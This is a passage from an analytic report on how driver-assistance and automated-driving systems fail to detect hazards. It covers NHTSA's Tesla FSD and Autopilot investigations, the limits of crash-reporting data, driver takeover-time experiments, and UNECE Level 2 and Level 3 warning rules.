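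Tesla faces the same trade-off over when to trigger an alert. NHTSA asked how often the software correctly flags poor visibility, how often it raises a false alarm and how often it misses a real problem. It also asked about every update since April 2023 meant to reduce false detections and needless braking in such conditions, and any trade-offs Tesla observed. Raising the alert threshold could make the car more pleasant to use on most days but leave the driver without a warning in fog. Tesla's answers would show whether it accepted more missed warnings in exchange for fewer false alarms, and to what extent.

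### Tesla's reply and its missing data

Tesla has told NHTSA that an update to the degradation software "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. Tesla did not say that the update would have prevented any of them, and an earlier alert could have affected a crash without giving the driver enough time to avoid it. Tesla apparently did not find that the update could have affected the other six.

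Tesla began developing the update on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA and seven months after the crash itself. This timing suggests but doesn't prove that the crash prompted the work. When NHTSA upgraded the investigation, it did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

Tesla also says a later change, "direct photon-counting", eliminates the degradation that glare causes. This would give the software a better image and so reduce the need for a glare alert. It seems much less likely to help in dense fog or dust, where light from the vehicle ahead may not reach the camera. NHTSA has asked Tesla to assess whether the change would have improved detection in each crash.

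Another question concerns an internal document called "Radar Saves Us", which Tesla gave NHTSA during the preliminary evaluation. NHTSA considers it relevant to how Tesla understood the limits of relying on cameras. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) infers that the document almost certainly contains an analysis in which radar detects what cameras miss. The document's title makes that a reasonable guess, but its contents aren't public. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, had told Electrek's editor that ordinary radar added more noise than information, so safety would be "higher with pure vision".

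The public record is one-sided partly because Tesla asked NHTSA to keep much of its earlier submission confidential, arguing that it reveals how the technology works and how Tesla investigates incidents. The new answers were due on 12 August 2026, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave Tesla until 23 September for eight of them, including the crash data, the radar document and the history of driver alerts. The investigation was still open in October, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*. NHTSA has expressed concerns about the system but has not concluded that it is defective.

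#### Crashes that are hard to find

The nine crashes may be an undercount. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labeling had prevented it from uniformly identifying crashes that occurred with FSD engaged. NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting during part of the period. In a separate inquiry into traffic violations by cars using FSD, Tesla said it had 8,313 records to review by hand and could review about 300 a day, which would take about four weeks (NHTSA, 2026).

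Silent failures, in which the software doesn't register a problem, may be the hardest to find. If a car crashes in fog without registering a visibility problem, a search of the fleet's logs for visibility alerts will miss it. An engineer would have to find the crash another way, such as through an airbag deployment, video or a police report, and then work out what the cameras could have shown. NHTSA hasn't said how Tesla searched, so it isn't clear how much this affected the count.

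### The Autopilot investigation and the 2023 recall

NHTSA's earlier investigation of Autopilot covered many more crashes, but it led to a remedy aimed at drivers. It began in August 2021 with 11 crashes at emergency scenes, many of them marked by flares, cones or flashing lights. NHTSA had 16 such crashes when it upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis (EA22002) in June 2022. In the crashes with video, the driver could have seen the scene for an average of eight seconds before impact.

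In most of the 16 crashes, the car gave a forward collision warning immediately before impact, and in about half, emergency braking intervened. Autopilot gave up control less than one second before impact on average. The warnings show that the software usually detected a hazard, but late, whereas in the Williston crash the car gave no collision warning.

The federal crash files count a crash if the system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before it, so a last-second disengagement wouldn't make it appear there that Autopilot was off, though some people have read these disengagements as a trick to do that. They also aren't good evidence that the system had recognized its own mistake, because emergency braking or a driver grabbing the wheel can also end automated steering. Whatever the reason for the disengagement, the driver has time to do almost nothing.

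By the time NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024, it had reviewed 956 crashes. It set aside about half, because the data were insufficient, another vehicle was at fault or Autopilot played no part. In 211 of the rest, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to respond to. NHTSA could measure how long the hazard had been visible in 109 crashes. The hazard was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of them and at least ten seconds in 19. IoT World Today's *NHTSA Investigates Tesla Crashes in Low Visibility Conditions* reports at least 13 fatal crashes.

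NHTSA concluded that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers engaged. In December 2023, Tesla recalled 2,031,220 vehicles, although it disagreed with NHTSA's analysis. The recall's software update made visual alerts more prominent, simplified turning Autosteer on and off, and added checks. After the update, the car could also suspend Autosteer for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention.

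None of these changes helps the car detect a parked fire engine or detect that it has missed one. The remedy relies on the driver to notice the hazard, which is the driver's role at Level 2. This makes sense when the hazard is in view for eight seconds, but much less sense when it appears two seconds ahead.

The remedy may not have worked well even for its intended purpose. In April 2024, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether it was adequate, citing crashes in updated cars and the agency's own tests. On 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove through a closed section of freeway in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD engaged. Digital Trends points out that investigators had not confirmed that FSD was active, and that findings about Autopilot don't automatically apply to FSD.

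#### Ford and openpilot

NHTSA has been investigating Ford's BlueCruise since April 2024, following the San Antonio and Philadelphia crashes. When it upgraded the investigation in January 2025, it cited limits in how the system detects stationary vehicles in some conditions, including at night. This investigation concerns detection, unlike the Autopilot recall, which dealt with driver attention.

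In September 2026, NHTSA began looking into openpilot, driver-assistance software from comma.ai that owners add to cars built by other companies. The software runs on a separate device with its own cameras, so in a crash the carmaker's crash module may record the car's speed and braking but not what openpilot detected. Investigators therefore also need the device's logs.

### What the federal crash files contain

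Much of NHTSA's evidence comes from a standing order, issued in June 2021, that requires companies to report certain crashes involving driving automation. Companies must report a crash involving Level 2 driver assistance only if it involves a death, a person taken to hospital, an airbag deployment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For automated driving systems, property damage alone can make a crash reportable.

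NHTSA relaxed the order in 2025. Companies no longer have to report Level 2 crashes if the only trigger was that a vehicle needed towing, and they have to report property damage in a minor driverless crash only if it exceeds $1,000. The change spares them some paperwork on trivial incidents, but it also means that a drop in reports after June 2025 may reflect the new thresholds instead of safer cars. A crash in which a Level 2 system fails without warning and wrecks the car can now go unreported if no airbag deploys and nobody is injured.

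Companies also differ in how much they learn about their own crashes. A connected car can send a report within minutes, while the maker of an unconnected car may depend on a complaint or a lawsuit, so the maker with better connected cars appears to have more crashes. According to Teslarati's *Tesla plans big safety improvements for Full Self-Driving v15* (2026), Tesla accounts for the large majority of Level 2 crash reports, partly because its cars cover far more assisted miles than its rivals' cars.

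Even Tesla lacks data on many crashes involving its cars. When NHTSA closed the Autopilot investigation, it said that Tesla mostly receives data on crashes in which an airbag or similar device deploys, and that airbags deploy in only about 18 percent of police-reported crashes. A damaged antenna or a poor phone signal can also prevent a car from sending data.

The files contain even less information about warnings. They record whether automation was in use and how severe the crash was, but what the system detected or signalled can usually be learned only from the written narrative. Companies may ask NHTSA to withhold that narrative and the software version as confidential. In November 2026, Hill and Parkinson found three more fatal crashes in the filings and reported that redactions limit what the public can learn from them (*Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*). Readers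 can count such crashes but may not be able to tell whether any of the cars gave an alert.

### California's disengagement reports

California used to publish a record that came closer to providing what the federal files lack. Companies testing automated cars there had to report each time the system detected a failure and switched off, or the test driver had to take over for safety. They also had to state who or what initiated each of these disengagements. In principle, anyone could compare how often the system detected a problem with how often the human noticed one first.

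In practice, the comparison was poor. Companies had some discretion over which takeovers safety required. A company would also report fewer takeovers if it tested on quiet streets instead of seeking out difficult junctions, or if its test drivers were relaxed rather than cautious. Some disengagements could result from a broken sensor, which is poor evidence about perception errors. The most serious omission was errors that neither the software nor the driver noticed, since these led to no disengagement.

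California has since replaced these reports. Under its revised rules, companies report system failures that affect the driving, along with hard braking and vehicles getting stuck in traffic. Hard braking may be a useful sign that a system detected something late. But a company might not count failing to detect a van as a system failure. The new data are probably better for judging how robotaxis disrupt traffic than whether they detect their own errors.

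### The missing denominator

Every source so far starts from something that went wrong. Measuring how reliably a system warns also requires the cases where it warned and nothing happened. Suppose a fleet runs into dangerous glare 100,000 times, and the driver crashes in 1 percent of the cases where no timely warning comes. The table shows what the crash files would contain under different assumptions about the warnings. All the values are invented.

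| Share of cases with a timely warning | Crash risk after a warning | Crashes without a warning | Crashes with a warning | Share of crashes without a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 500 | 50 | 91% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 100 | 90 | 53% |
| 90% | 0.01% | 100 | 9 | 92% |

The first and last systems have almost the same crash records, with about nine in ten crashes happening without a timely warning. Yet one system warns half the time and the other nine times in ten. The system that warns more often usually prevents the crash when it does, so most of its successful warnings never appear in the crash files.

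The nine FSD crashes have the same limitation. They are good evidence that Tesla's software can fail to detect glare, fog and dust, but not of how often it does. NHTSA has asked Tesla for its mileage in each driving mode for every month since July 2024, which would let the agency calculate crashes per mile. Warnings per encounter with glare would be more useful, but somebody would have to identify the encounters independently of the software's alerts. Reviewers could do this using recorded video from a random sample of drives, but it would be expensive.

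Even without the denominator needed to calculate an exact failure rate, a regulator has reason to ask why an alert came too late in a fatal crash, especially if the cause is common to millions of cars. The missing denominator is a problem when someone compares makers by their number of crash reports or treats a lack of reports as proof that the warnings work.

### Why a low crash rate doesn't settle the question

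Crash rates are usually calculated per mile driven. Tesla reports that cars using FSD travel about 5.1 to 5.7 million miles between collisions that deploy an airbag, more than seven times an estimated US average of about 699,000 miles. But the average American car is older and has fewer safety features than a Tesla. Teslas driven manually with features such as emergency braking switched on travel about 2.1 million miles between such collisions. Teslarati reports that cars using FSD travel 2.4 to 2.7 times as far as these Teslas between collisions.

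Even the smaller ratio may overstate FSD's safety, since drivers choose when to use it and may take over on the roads where crashes are most likely. Senator Markey's office (2026), citing a Reuters investigation, told NHTSA that Tesla appears to have used misleading and incomplete statistics to promote FSD. The figures also measure the car and its driver together. If FSD fails to detect a truck and doesn't warn the driver, but the driver brakes in time, the drive still adds to FSD's crash-free miles.

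Robotaxi statistics avoid this last problem because nobody is in the driver's seat. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (2025), Kusano and colleagues found 92 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, and 96 percent fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, than expected for human drivers on comparable roads. Kusano works for Waymo, and matching human drivers to the same streets and crash definitions involves judgement. Still, the study is strong evidence that the cars crash less often, because the differences are large and it covers far more driving than any track test.

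A fleet's crash rate is weak evidence of whether its vehicles detect their own perception errors. Suppose one robotaxi makes a single dangerous perception error every million miles and never notices it, while another makes 100 and catches 99 in time to slow down. If every uncaught error leads to a crash, both crash once per million miles, even though only the second can detect its own errors. Crash rates also depend on speed, driving style and whether other drivers get out of the way.

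The difference would matter when conditions changed. If the first company took its cars to a city with unfamiliar vehicles or thick fog, its errors might multiply, and nothing in the car would catch them. The second company's cars might stop more often and delay traffic, but its engineers could use those stops to find where perception was failing. A better test would compare the errors a car flagged during a drive with all the errors people later found in the recordings, including those that led to no crash. Waymo and its competitors have the recordings to do this. Even the number of requests to remote staff, which they don't disclose, would give a rough indication of how often the software flags uncertainty.

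## What drivers can do with a late warning, or none

When driver-assistance software misses a truck, the driver is often the only safeguard left. Experiments show how much warning drivers need and how often they step in when no warning comes. Some concern Level 2 driver assistance, and others simulate Level 3. The results don't apply to robotaxis, whose passengers don't drive.

### How long it takes to take over

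Researchers usually measure takeover time, which runs from the warning, or from the start of the hazard if there is no warning, to the driver's first use of the brake, the steering wheel or a takeover button. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 experiments with 4,556 participants. The mean of the 520 average takeover times, one for each group and condition, was 2.72 seconds.

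Average takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, and the longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown. Drivers take longer when they have more time, because they check the mirrors and adjust their seat before taking over. The overall mean therefore combines emergencies with leisurely handovers and doesn't measure how fast a driver can respond.

Comparisons within the same experiment are more informative. The table shows the average change in takeover time that Zhang and colleagues found for several conditions. The averages for closed eyes, sound and other traffic each come from five or fewer experiments.

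| Condition | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Driver is holding a phone or other device | +1.33 s |
| Driver is doing a visual task with free hands | +0.29 s |
| Driver's eyes were closed beforehand | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic is nearby | +0.49 s |
| Car gives a takeover request, compared with none | −0.58 s |
| Request includes a sound, compared with a visual request alone | −1.41 s |
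| Driver is taking over for the second time in the experiment | −1.00 s |

Holding a device delays the driver much more than looking at a fixed screen does, partly because the driver has to move an arm back to the wheel. At 69 mph, a car travels 41 metres in 1.33 seconds.

The real delays are probably longer than these averages suggest. Drivers who never responded had no takeover time, so the averages leave them out. Most of the experiments also tested the same people several times, and practice makes drivers faster. Only five of the 129 experiments used a real car, and people may respond differently in a simulator, where a crash can't hurt them.

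Crashes also depend more on the slowest drivers than on the average driver. In *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk*, a simulator experiment with 30 people, the mean takeover time was 3.12 seconds, with a standard deviation of 0.62 seconds. If the times followed a bell curve, about one takeover in 40 would have taken longer than 4.3 seconds. Real takeover times tend to include more very slow responses than a bell curve would.

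A driver can also take over quickly with a poor grasp of the surrounding traffic. Pipkorn (2022), in *The driver response process in assisted and automated driving*, ran experiments on test tracks and public roads. For up to 15 seconds after a takeover request, drivers looked at the road ahead less than they did in ordinary driving.

### The time budget at 69 mph

A useful warning has to leave time to respond and then room to brake. If the driver takes r seconds to respond at speed v and then brakes at a constant rate a, the car covers

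v × r + v²/(2a)

before it stops. Dividing by v gives the latest useful moment for the warning, r + v/(2a) seconds before the car would have reached the obstacle at its original speed.

At 69 mph, a car travels 77 metres during a 2.5-second response, which is slightly faster than the average in the meta-analysis. It travels another 68 metres while braking at 7 metres per second squared, which is hard braking on a dry road. To stop in time, the driver therefore needs the warning 145 metres from the obstacle, or about 4.7 seconds before impact. A driver who responds in one second needs it 3.2 seconds before impact. The next table shows the speed at which the car would hit a stationary obstacle, or the side of a crossing trailer, after later warnings. It assumes that the brakes reach full force at once.

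| Warning before impact | Distance at the warning | Impact speed with a 2.5 s response | Impact speed with a 1 s response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 s | 6 m | 69 mph | 69 mph |
| 1 s | 31 m | 69 mph | 69 mph |
| 2.1 s | 65 m | 69 mph | 49 mph |
| 3 s | 93 m | 61 mph | 21 mph |
| 4 s | 123 m | 39 mph | Stops in time |
| 4.7 s | 145 m | Stops just in time | Stops in time |

Many of the signals in crash records came too late for a driver to slow the car, even with the shorter response time in the table. The alert in Tempe sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, and in the emergency-scene crashes Autopilot gave up control an average of less than one second before impact. The car in Delray Beach gave no alert.

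To earn points in the IIHS trailer test, a warning must come at least 2.1 seconds before impact, at speeds up to 70 km/h (43 mph). By the same calculation, braking from 70 km/h takes up 1.4 of those seconds, so a driver warned at the minimum would have to respond within 0.7 seconds to stop short of the trailer. Even if the driver can't stop in time, the warning can reduce the speed of the crash or get the driver to steer.

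#### When steering needs less time

Steering around an obstacle can take less time than stopping for it. A car that accelerates sideways at a constant rate b takes √(2y/b) seconds to move y metres. To clear a stopped car of about its own width, it has to move roughly 2 metres, which takes one second at 4 metres per second squared. This time doesn't depend on the car's forward speed, whereas the v/(2a) seconds for braking increase with speed. With these values, steering is quicker above about 31 mph. At 69 mph, a driver with a 2.5-second response would need a warning 3.5 seconds before impact to steer clear and 4.7 seconds before impact to stop.

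Swerving only works if the next lane or the shoulder is free and the driver can keep control afterwards. It helps much less when a trailer is crossing the road. A car heading for the middle of a 16-metre trailer would have to move about 9 metres sideways to miss it. That takes 2.1 seconds, nearly as long as braking, and would probably carry the car off the road.

### An obstacle without a warning

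Drivers who get no warning have to notice the hazard themselves and realize that the car won't deal with it. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports three test-track experiments at Volvo with 106 drivers, many of whom didn't realize the car wouldn't act. The main result comes from 76 of them, of whom 21 (28 percent) hit an obstacle while looking at it. With a sample that size, the underlying rate could plausibly be from 19 to 39 percent.

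*Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) reanalysed video of these 76 drivers. Each had spent 30 minutes in a Volvo XC90 that followed another car at up to 70 km/h. A safety driver in the back seat helped simulate almost perfect driver assistance. The researchers had told participants to supervise the car and step in when needed, and had given objects in the lane as an example of something it might not handle. Sixty of the drivers had received classroom training on this.

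The car in front suddenly left the lane, revealing an inflatable car or a garbage bag about 60 metres, or three seconds, ahead. The test car did not warn the driver or brake. Braking from 70 km/h takes up 1.4 of those three seconds and steering takes up about one, so most alert drivers could have avoided the object by braking or steering.

All but one of the 76 drivers kept their eyes on the road for the last two seconds, so looking away does not by itself explain the crashes. The object had also been visible earlier, from the top of a rise 11 seconds away, before the car in front hid it again. In the main experiment, the typical driver showed some sign of surprise about 7.5 seconds before reaching the object. But a third of the drivers who crashed never put their hands on the wheel, almost half never began to steer, and none braked.

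When the researchers questioned the drivers afterwards, 95 percent of those who had crashed said they had expected the car to act. Most also said they had realized too late, or not at all, that they needed to intervene. They had seen the obstacle but wrongly predicted how the car would respond.

Pipkorn and colleagues reserve the term "silent failure" for a system that isn't working as intended. They don't use it here because the researchers had disclosed the limitation in advance. The distinction matters to an engineer or a court, but the driver gets no information in either case.

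#### Hands on the wheel

Many cars monitor a driver's attention by checking for hands on the wheel, so the researchers required 30 of the drivers to keep theirs there. Nine of these 30 crashed (30 percent), compared with 12 of the 46 who could take their hands off (26 percent). The hands-on group did not start steering any earlier. The sample is too small to rule out a moderate benefit or harm, but the results make it hard to believe that touching the wheel is enough to prevent crashes.

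Drivers can learn to pass a hands-on-wheel check without following the traffic, because the check shows only that a hand is on the wheel. In *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, an interview study, users of Tesla's software describe the check as a chore. One had been listening to music or talking on the phone and "forgot to do the nudging", so the system shut off. Another said it was hard to show the car that their hands were on the wheel without accidentally switching Autopilot off.

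Keeping hands on the wheel may help more when the car steers wrongly than when it misses a truck ahead, because the driver can feel the wheel turn and resist it. Pipkorn and colleagues cite a 2017 experiment by Llaneras and colleagues in which drivers who ignored reminders to look at the road had to put their hands back on the wheel. Those drivers responded better when the car drifted out of its lane without warning. When the car misses a truck, it keeps going straight, so the driver feels no change in the wheel.

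#### Trust

All 21 drivers who crashed said afterwards that they had strongly trusted the car to handle the obstacle. Another 25 drivers with high trust avoided it, as did all four with moderate trust and all 26 with low trust. The typical high-trust driver began steering 1.1 seconds before reaching the obstacle, while the typical low-trust driver began 1.9 seconds before. Steering clear takes about a second, so the typical high-trust driver had almost no margin.

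However, the drivers gave these ratings after the event, and someone who has just hit a garbage bag without steering may explain it by saying that he trusted the car. Pipkorn and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the link as an association. The link is still consistent with the timing, which they measured from video and the car's signals.

The track may have made crashes more likely. The drivers knew they were in an experiment, a safety driver sat behind them and a balloon car couldn't hurt them, so some may have waited to see what would happen, which few people would do on a motorway. On the other hand, they had used the system for half an hour, shortly after researchers told them about its limits, while an owner may have used one for months without a serious failure and forgotten the warnings in the manual. It isn't clear which difference matters more, so the 28 percent is better evidence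 that the problem exists than of how common it is.

### Silent steering failures

Other experiments have tested failures that the driver can notice from the car's movement. In *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020) had people supervise a simulated car in a bend. At some point in every 15-second trial, the software began to steer wrongly, and the car drifted towards the edge of the road with no alert. Participants had to pull a paddle behind the wheel to take over. The researchers varied how quickly the car would leave the road if nobody acted.

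Mole and colleagues cite earlier laboratory studies in which drivers responded within one to two seconds when the need to steer was urgent and obvious. Their own participants took longer, and varied more, when the drift was slow. The delay is harmless if there is enough time to respond, but it also means that a gentle failure can go unnoticed for longer. Responses also changed when participants counted target letters in a stream of speech, a task that occupied their minds but left their eyes free. When the researchers used their results to simulate how new drivers would respond to plausible failures, the model predicted many unsafe outcomes.

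These conditions were in some ways easy for the driver. The participants' only task, apart from the letters in some trials, was to keep the car on the road. They also met failures repeatedly within a session, while a driver on a real road might go months without one. A drifting car also gives the driver a visible error to react to. When software misses a stopped vehicle, the only sign is that the car doesn't brake, and the driver has to know when it should have started braking.

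How well drivers can respond to a late warning, or none, is hard to judge because they adjust to a car that usually brakes for them. Mole and colleagues describe an experiment by Piccinini and colleagues in which adaptive cruise control failed, without warning, to respond to a braking car ahead. The drivers braked later than people driving manually. One explanation is that they ignored the growing image of the car ahead for longer because they expected their own car to slow down.

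Drivers show a similar delay in responding to hazards that don't involve a failure. In *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, a simulator study, drivers using hands-off assistance made their first relevant manoeuvre later than drivers in manual control, with less time left before a collision. Most of the manual drivers had acted before the hazard became urgent.

### The same obstacle with a request

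*It's about time! Earlier take-over requests in automated driving enable safer responses* (Pipkorn, Tivesten and Dozza, 2022) repeated the Volvo scenario, this time warning some of the drivers. All 48 drivers were Volvo employees, and they met the inflatable car in the same way after 30 minutes. Thirty-three had been riding in a simulated automated car, where they could read or use a phone, and received a takeover request 9 or 18 seconds before the obstacle. The other 15 steered for themselves while using adaptive cruise control and received no request.

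| System | Warning | Drivers | Drivers who crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated driver assistance (2018) | None | 76 | 21 |
| Adaptive cruise control (2022) | None | 15 | 0 |
| Simulated automated driving (2022) | Request 9 s before the obstacle | 17 | 0 |
| Simulated automated driving (2022) | Request 18 s before the obstacle | 16 | 0 |

Drivers who were free to look away did better than drivers who were told to watch. The request to take over gave them time to put down what they were doing and made clear that they now had to drive. Drivers given 18 seconds' notice often began braking before the obstacle came into view. The researchers chose 9 seconds as the shorter notice because some drivers in an earlier test had needed up to 6 seconds to switch the automation off.

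More surprisingly, none of the 15 drivers using cruise control crashed. They had no warning either, but they were steering. In the 2018 experiments, 8 of the 30 drivers who met the inflatable car hit it. At that rate, the chance of all 15 cruise-control drivers avoiding a crash would be about 1 percent. The groups were small and took part years apart, so other differences may have contributed. Still, the result suggests that keeping drivers busy with part of the driving helps them understand that they are responsible for the rest.

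A second experiment had a similar outcome. Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2022), in *Automation aftereffects*, gave 17 drivers 9 to 11 seconds' warning to take over before they reached traffic cones that simulated roadworks. Nobody crashed, whether the automation had been on for 4.5 or 14 minutes, but one driver failed to switch it off within the 6 seconds allowed.

These experiments show what people can do with early notice, which the researchers could give because they knew where the balloon car was. They timed the request to come before the car in front moved aside. A real system could give such notice of the end of a mapped motorway or of known roadworks, but not of a truck it has missed without registering any problem. A Level 3 driver might be reading when the car reached that truck, and would presumably do worse than the Volvo drivers, who were looking at the road.

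### Warnings that drivers miss

A timely warning is also useless if the driver doesn't notice it. Ford studied this before it released BlueCruise, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Hands-Free Driving Systems Confuse Drivers, but Carmakers Push for More*. The newspaper reviewed unredacted versions of documents that Ford had given NHTSA.

In June 2018, Ford had more than 40 people drive a Cadillac with Super Cruise, a hands-free system from General Motors, on a highway in Michigan. Eighty percent didn't notice the first warning to take back the wheel, a flashing green light, but they noticed later ones. A quarter wrongly believed that if the automatic steering failed and the car left its lane, the system would correct it.

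In California in 2019, Ford tested a system it was developing. When it simulated an event that required drivers to take the wheel, 10 percent of them didn't respond to the first prompts. Sixty percent wrongly thought the system would return the car to its lane if it veered out. More than half didn't press the correct button for adaptive cruise control.

Ford told The Wall Street Journal that it had refined the dashboard graphics and alert wording before launch. It also said that new users learned quickly and nearly all participants in its pre-launch tests understood the critical parts of the features after one drive. The company has found no sign since that customers are confused, and points to the eye-tracking camera that alerts drivers who look away. General Motors said the 2018 results don't reflect its current system or how familiar customers now are with hands-free driving.

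Both companies have a point about the age of the results. The studies tested prototypes or early systems with drivers new to them, and pre-launch studies are meant to find such problems. But Ford's evidence of improvement mostly concerns what drivers understand, and a driver who knows that a car may miss an obstacle can still fail to recognize, with three seconds left, that it has just missed one. The Volvo drivers had also been taught the limits of their system, and 28 percent still crashed.

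The missed green light also fits the finding that drivers take over much later when a request is only visual. Carmakers often start with a quiet signal and add sound or vibration if the driver doesn't react. This is sensible when the driver has only let go of the wheel. In an emergency at 69 mph, the car travels another 31 metres for every second the driver doesn't notice the signal.

### Showing the driver how sure the car is

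A car could continuously display its confidence level in its own perception, using a dashboard bar or a strip of light that changes colour, so that the driver could watch more closely when confidence fell. Zhang and colleagues' meta-analysis includes experiments with similar displays, in which lights at the edge of the driver's view indicated the state of the automation or the surroundings. On average, these lights made almost no difference to takeover time.

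This result is discouraging but not decisive. Takeover time is measured from the request or the hazard, so it doesn't show whether a driver had already put down a phone because the display light had changed. In the same meta-analysis, drivers who could anticipate a request responded about half a second faster, though few studies tested this. At 69 mph, a car travels about 15 metres in that time. The meta-analysis also didn't measure whether drivers' trust came to match what the system could do, which is the main purpose of such a display.

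The Volvo results give some reason to try showing drivers how confident the software is, since only drivers with high trust crashed. A display that lowered trust at the right moments might have prompted some of them to steer sooner. But if the software fails to detect a trailer in a clear image, its confidence stays high, and a reassuring display would strengthen the driver's expectation that the car will brake.

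False alarms would make a warning even less effective. Monitors for missed objects raise so many that a driver who saw every one would soon have good reason to ignore the display. It would help if the car asked the driver only to look at the road and get ready, not to take over. A false alarm would then ask little more of Level 2 drivers than they should be doing anyway, so the car could give the signal earlier and on weaker evidence. But drivers would probably start ignoring this request too if it rarely mattered. Measuring that would take weeks of driving with realistic false alarms, and most takeover experiments last less than an hour.

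### Would an attentive driver have seen it?

After a crash, manufacturers often say that the driver could have seen the hazard, and in many cases this is true. The hazard was in view for at least five seconds at Williston, in San Antonio and in more than half of the Autopilot crashes for which NHTSA could measure visibility. At 69 mph, that gives a driver who takes 2.5 seconds to respond enough room to stop.

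The argument is weaker when the hazard appears late. In Delray Beach, the driver had only about two seconds after the truck began to cross to start braking in time. Many drivers with a foot near the brake would have done so, but an average takeover would have been too slow.

Drivers in the Volvo experiments crashed even though they were attentive in the sense of looking at the road. They would very probably have avoided the obstacle if they had also been ready to act as though the car would do nothing. Driver assistance makes that readiness difficult because the car usually does act. A driver who has watched it slow for a hundred stopped cars has good reason to expect it to slow for the next one.

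A driver who waits to see whether the car will brake by itself may find out too late to stop. Five seconds from a stopped vehicle, the car may not have braked because it doesn't need to yet. But at 69 mph, the driver has to be braking hard by 2.2 seconds before impact to stop in time. In AAA's 2022 tests, which were at lower speeds, one car began automatic braking only 0.9 seconds before impact.

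Victor and colleagues describe a related problem as an irony of automation. The better the system is, the less attention drivers pay to it and the less able they are to take over. A better system can still be safer overall. Suppose a system misses one stopped vehicle in 1,000, and drivers fail to respond to 28 percent of the misses. About one approach in 3,600 would end in a crash. If engineers cut the misses to one in 10,000 but drivers became so trusting that they failed to respond to 60 percent of them, about one approach in 16,700 would end in a crash. Misses would fall tenfold, but crashes would fall by a factor of less than five. The 60 percent and the miss rates are invented, and nobody knows how quickly trust grows in practice.

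Some drivers supervise worse than others. Pipkorn and colleagues cite an analysis of the drivers' glances during the 30 minutes before the obstacle appeared. About 70 percent of those who later crashed had paid little attention to the road ahead, and slow reactions to attention reminders were another sign of risk. A car could use such signs to switch assistance off for some drivers long before an emergency, but it would still miss drivers who look straight ahead and expect the car to brake.

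Reminders kept most of the Volvo drivers watching the road with their hands on the wheel, but didn't correct what the drivers expected. Victor and colleagues conclude that designers should either build a system that doesn't rely on the driver or make it unmistakable that the driver is in charge. Results from the 15 cruise-control drivers suggest that leaving drivers some of the steering could do the latter, though it would take away much of the comfort that attracts buyers to hands-free driving.

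## Rules on warning, takeover and driver monitoring

Most rules on automated cars require a warning only once the car has detected a problem. This works for a failed radar or the end of a mapped motorway, but not for a truck the software has missed. The rules differ in how thoroughly the car must check itself, how much notice the human gets and what happens if nobody responds.

### What Level 2 leaves to the driver

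J3016, the SAE International standard that defines the levels of driving automation, isn't a law, but regulators base rules on it. Under the standard, a Level 2 driver is responsible for noticing failures, and there are some events the system cannot recognize or respond to, as the NTSB points out in its report on the two Ford crashes.

Tesla relied on J3016 when it told the NTSB that the driver decides where a Level 2 system is suitable. The standard partly supports this. Under the standard, a system at Level 3 or above should switch on only inside its operational design domain, and there is no such requirement for Level 2. But the standard also describes Level 2 features as having a limited domain and discusses the need for manufacturers to define that domain clearly.

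In reply, the NTSB pointed to the limits in Tesla's manual, which also ruled out city streets, sharp curves and bad weather with poor visibility. Yet the software let drivers turn on Autopilot wherever the lane markings were good enough. The NTSB argued that the car should enforce such limits itself, because drivers may otherwise misuse the system.

In 2017, the NTSB asked NHTSA to develop a way to check that manufacturers build in these limits. NHTSA replied that it had no plans to do so and would use its defect powers if a problem emerged. The NTSB later listed the lack of such a check as a contributing cause of the Delray Beach crash, along with Tesla's failure to restrict Autopilot.

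The NTSB has the better case on safety. Drivers can choose suitable roads only if they know what the software tends to miss, and when Autopilot switches on without a warning, they could easily assume that the road is suitable.

### Level 3: at least ten seconds to respond

The UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) hosts the forum that writes vehicle regulations for Europe, Japan and many other countries. The forum's UN Regulation No 157 covers Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways. It took effect in 2021 for speeds up to 60 km/h and now covers speeds up to 130 km/h.

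Regulation 157 comes closest to requiring a car to detect its own failures. The system has to check itself for faults and confirm that it is performing properly. The regulation gives the example of confirming that the sensors have detected at least one object at their declared range since the car started. This check would reveal a badly misaligned radar, but a sensor that passes it can still miss a later object.

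When the system detects a failure or is about to leave its domain, it issues a "transition demand", the regulation's term for a takeover request. The request must become more insistent within four seconds. If the driver still hasn't taken over, the car starts to slow down, normally no sooner than ten seconds after the request began. It brakes at up to 4 metres per second squared, with its hazard lights on, until it stops. After a severe failure, it may start slowing down at once.

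Ten seconds is longer than most drivers in takeover experiments needed, but at 130 km/h a car travels 361 metres in that time and another 163 metres while braking to a stop. The rule therefore suits problems that the system can anticipate. If an obstacle appears suddenly, the system has to brake by itself, which it can do only if it detects the obstacle.

### Driver assistance: warnings and a stop

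Level 2 has a separate regulation, UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which took effect on 22 September 2024 and calls these products driver control assistance systems. Its introduction says that the driver remains responsible at all times and that the system may fail to recognize certain conditions. The car must monitor whether the driver's hands are on the wheel, whether the driver's eyes are on the road, or both. If the driver does not respond to its warnings, the car must come to a complete stop.

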